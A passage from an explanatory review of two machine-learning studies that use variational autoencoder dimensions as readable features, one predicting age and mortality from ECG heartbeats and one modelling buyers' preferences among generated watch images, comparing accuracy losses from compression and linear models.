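The models in the last two rows receive the same 80 numbers, so the further loss of 1.66 years comes from linearity rather than missing information. This is about two-thirds of the total loss of 2.54 years. For death within five years, compression caused a loss of 0.06 and linearity a loss of 0.05. Half of the compression loss came from discarding the rhythm, which can vary in ways that one beat doesn't show.

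The drop in performance from using the VAE is surprising because its reconstructions were accurate, with an average error of 0.006 millivolts and a correlation with the original that rounds to 1.00. The ResNet evidently used details too small to affect these figures. When Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained a ResNet on original beats and tested it on reconstructed ones, its performance fell by 9% on average. A ResNet trained on reconstructed beats did about equally well on both kinds.

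Some of the lost detail may not be worth keeping. Patlatzoglou and colleagues mention spikes from pacemakers and small, rapid signals from muscles, which may correlate with age or death only in one hospital's data. The lower accuracy on patients from the same hospital doesn't show how the models would compare elsewhere.

### Does the linear gap reveal entanglement?

Patlatzoglou and colleagues take the gap between the linear model and the neural network as a sign that the factors are entangled. Linear mixing can't explain the gap, though, because a linear predictor compensates for the mixing by changing its weights, as the apple examples showed. Non-linear mixing could explain the gap, but so could a curved relationship between well-separated factors and the outcome.

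Suppose the risk of death is higher when a certain interval is unusually short or unusually long. A dimension that measured this interval perfectly could still get a weight near zero, because the two effects would cancel. A neural network could use the same dimension to detect both kinds of patient. The true factors might also interact, so that a long interval is dangerous only when the T wave is flat. So the gap is compatible with some entanglement but doesn't prove it. Patlatzoglou and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement is hard to assess here because nobody knows the true factors behind an ECG.

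A model that adds up a curve for each factor, instead of a straight line for each, would help distinguish these explanations. If it closed most of the gap, the straight lines would be the main problem. The model would remain fairly readable, because a cardiologist could still look at each curve separately.

### From the patient's age to a typical heartbeat

The weights of a linear model don't show what the heartbeats of older patients look like. To show this, Patlatzoglou and colleagues used a symbol-concept association network (SCAN), a second VAE that takes a label, such as an age, instead of a recording. Its training maximises

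label reconstruction − β × KL(q(z|label) ‖ prior) − λ × KL(q(z|recording) ‖ q(z|label)).

The last term pulls SCAN's distribution for a label towards the first VAE's distributions for recordings with that label. For factors unrelated to the label, the middle term returns SCAN's distribution to the prior. After training, a user can enter an age and have the first VAE's decoder generate a typical beat for that age. SCAN can also predict the age from a recording.

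SCAN's drawings are closer to Haufe and colleagues' patterns than to weights, so suppressor variables should stay unchanged in them. But the drawings don't show causation. Older patients are more likely to die within five years, so the typical beat for a high risk of death partly shows the effects of age.

SCAN predicted worse than the linear model on every task, with an age error of 10.76 years and AUCs of 0.81 for sex and 0.72 for death. SCAN predicts with a neural network, so linearity doesn't explain its worse performance. Patlatzoglou and colleagues attribute it to SCAN's reliance on factors that are well separated and related to the label.

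### Plausible to cardiologists, but not tested on them

In SCAN's drawings, older patients had lower spikes and a longer delay before the QRS complex, and patients at high risk of death had broader QRS complexes and flat or inverted T waves. Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared these changes with published findings and judged them compatible with clinical knowledge. They don't report testing whether cardiologists could name the 80 factors, judge a factor's value in a new recording or predict the linear model's output.

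The plausible drawings are also weak evidence that the individual factors are readable, because entering a different age changes many factors at once. If a rotation mixed all 80 factors, the averages for each age would rotate with them, and a decoder adjusted for the rotation would draw the same typical beats. A cardiologist could therefore find every drawing convincing even if no single factor had a clear meaning.

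The traversals of single factors run from −5 to 5. If a factor followed its standard bell curve, fewer than one recording in a million would lie outside that range, so the ends of a traversal can show a heartbeat that almost no patient has. These extremes make a factor's effect easy to see, but in practice a doctor has to recognise much smaller differences.

Other researchers have assumed that such factors are readable. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* uses them to study the genetics of the ECG and describes them as interpretable and easy to visualise.

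Another approach uses the deep network for the prediction and the factors only to explain it. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* fitted a linear regression from VAE factors to a deep network's predicted risk and showed traversals of the three most important factors. This loses no accuracy, but the explanation is only as good as the regression's fit to the network's predictions. The results on age and death suggest that the regression could miss a good deal of what the network predicts.

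### Six dimensions of a watch

*Generative Interpretable Visual Design* (Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar, 2024) looks for the visual features that influence which watches people like, without having an expert list them first. It uses photographs of 6,187 watches auctioned at Christie's between 2010 and 2020, and the photographs were reduced to 128 by 128 pixels.

Nobody had labelled features such as dial size, but the auction records gave each watch's brand, period, material, price and movement (the type of mechanism). Sisodia and colleagues used these as proxy labels. They trained a β-TCVAE together with a small neural network that predicts the labels from z, and added a penalty for the network's errors to the training objective. They reasoned that if Cartier watches tend to have rectangular dials, a dimension for dial shape helps to predict the brand, and the β-TCVAE's penalty on total correlation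 discourages the model from mixing other features into that dimension.

The impossibility theorem still applies here, so the case for proxy labels is empirical. The network that predicts the labels is non-linear, and if it were flexible enough, it could undo a reversible mixture of the dimensions and predict the labels equally well.

The main evidence is UDR, which measures how closely different training runs agree. UDR was 0.398 with brand, period and movement as labels, compared with 0.131 without labels. That combination scored highest of the 31, but 17 others scored above 0.2, including every combination of four or five labels. Single labels made little difference, and the combination of material, movement and price scored only 0.078.

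All 18 combinations that scored above 0.2 used a β of at least 40, and none of the other 13 did, so the strong penalty on dependence may explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers chose β = 18 for the unlabelled model to maximise UDR. Labels could also raise UDR by giving every run the same target, whether or not the resulting dimensions match real factors.

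The best model had 20 dimensions, of which six visibly changed the watch. After looking at the traversals, Sisodia and colleagues named these six dial size, dial colour, strap colour, rim colour, dial shape and knob size. The strongest correlation between any two was 0.17, so the weights of a linear predictor should be fairly stable.

### What buyers saw in the dimensions

Unlike the ECG researchers, Sisodia and colleagues tested the names they gave their dimensions on people. In one survey, 99 people saw a diagram of the parts of a watch, then rows of generated watches in which one dimension changed. They were asked to say which part was changing and how. In another survey, 300 people saw pairs of watches that differed in one dimension and chose the more similar pair. This tested whether the encoder's scale matched their impressions.

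| Dimension | Agreement on what changes, with labels | Agreement on what changes, without labels | Agreement on amount, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial size | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Dial colour | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Strap colour | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Rim colour | 79% | 42% | 88% |
| Dial shape | 87% | 49% | 68% |
| Knob size | 70% | 56% | 85% |

Sisodia and colleagues report an average agreement of 86% on what changes, but the figures for the individual dimensions average 80%. The average agreement on the amount of change was 85%.

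The proxy labels tripled UDR, but people understood three of the six dimensions just as well without them. The labels helped with the other three, which were rim colour, dial shape and knob size. A representation with a low overall UDR can therefore still have several dimensions that people find clear.

The dial shape results show why it was useful to ask about amounts too. Most people saw that the shape was changing, but they agreed with the encoder's scale less often for this dimension than for any other. People have no familiar scale for shapes between a circle and a rectangle. A linear predictor multiplies the dimension's exact value by a weight, so someone could know the dimension's name and still misjudge its contribution.

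The method also worked to some extent on sneakers. It found three dimensions that the researchers could name. Using price as the label gave the highest UDR, 0.267, compared with 0.126 without labels, while using brand lowered it to 0.093. A company would therefore have to try several labels, then survey its customers to find out whether they understood the result.

### Predicting which watch people choose

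To estimate preferences, Sisodia and colleagues chose a low, medium and high value for each dimension and generated all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. They analysed the answers of 253 people, who each saw 15 pairs of these watches and picked the one whose style they preferred. The model gives each person i a set of six weights wᵢ, and

log-odds of choosing watch A over watch B = wᵢ·(z_A − z_B).

Fifteen choices are too few to estimate six weights reliably for one person. The model is therefore a hierarchical Bayesian one, in which people's weights come from a common distribution whose average depends on characteristics such as age, gender and income. If someone's choices provide little information, their estimated weights stay close to those of similar people.

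Strap colour had the largest average weight, at −1.7. The sign depends only on which end of the scale the encoder happened to make high. If two watches differ only by one unit in strap colour, a person with this weight chooses the one whose colour they prefer about 85% of the time. The average weight for dial shape was 0.018, which could mean that hardly anyone cared about the shape or that opposite tastes cancelled out. To tell which, a reader would have to look at the individual weights, and there are 1,518 of them for the 253 people.

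Sisodia and colleagues then predicted choices that they had held back from each person. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Input | Model | Information about the person | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dimensions | Linear | None | 63.0% |
| Six dimensions | Neural network | None | 65.8% |
| Six dimensions | Neural network | Characteristics | 67.5% |
| Six dimensions | Gradient boosting | Characteristics | 69.1% |
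| Images | Pretrained ResNet50 | Characteristics | 68.3% |
| Six dimensions | Linear, personal weights | Characteristics and other choices | 71.6% |
| Six dimensions | The same, with interactions | Characteristics and other choices | 70.7% |

The linear model with personal weights beat the pretrained network, but unlike the network, it could learn each person's taste from their other choices. When neither model had information about the person, the neural network did 2.8 points better than the linear model, though this is about the size of the variation between test runs. The results therefore show that a readable model can predict well, but not that linearity itself improves accuracy.

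A linear model also can't represent a preference for the middle of a scale. A person who prefers medium dials would get a weight near zero, which a reader could mistake for indifference. If someone likes larger dials, the model implies they would like an enormous dial even more. Sisodia and colleagues had this problem when they designed an ideal watch for each of two groups of buyers. The best design would have had infinitely large values, so they scaled it to the average distance of existing watches from the centre.

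### Why readability cost accuracy in only one case

Compression lost no information in the watch study because the decoder had generated every picture from the six dimensions. The fair comparison in the ECG study is between the ResNet given rebuilt beats and the neural network given the 80 factors, and the difference in their performance was again negligible. The ECG study also compared these models with ones given the original recordings, but the watch study had no equivalent.

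The outcomes differ as well. The participants judged only the style of the watches in the pictures, so features they couldn't see couldn't affect their choices. Tiny details in an ECG can contain information about a patient's age and survival whether or not anyone notices them, and a short list of dimensions that people can see in a drawing is likely to leave out some of that information.

Watches are also unusually easy to describe. In the interview *This Deep-Learning Method Unlocks New Possibilities for Segment-Specific Product Design*, Feng and Meng, two of the watch researchers, explain that their method needs products made of separate parts, such as a dial and a strap, that designers can vary independently. They expect it to work well for glasses, partly for clothes, and poorly for paintings. The parts of a heartbeat are less independent, since a single disease can change several waves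 at once.

The remaining difference is how much a linear sum can express. For the watches, letting the dimensions interact didn't improve the predictions once each person had their own weights. The ECG model used the same weights for every patient, and allowing non-linear combinations reduced the error in predicted age by 1.66 years.

The watch study does not show how well the six dimensions would predict choices between real watches. Buyers would also see the numerals, the hands and the maker's name, none of which has its own dimension. To measure how much accuracy is lost by omitting them, researchers could ask people to choose between the original photographs, then compare a linear model on the six dimensions with a network that takes the photographs as input. Both models should get the same information about each person.
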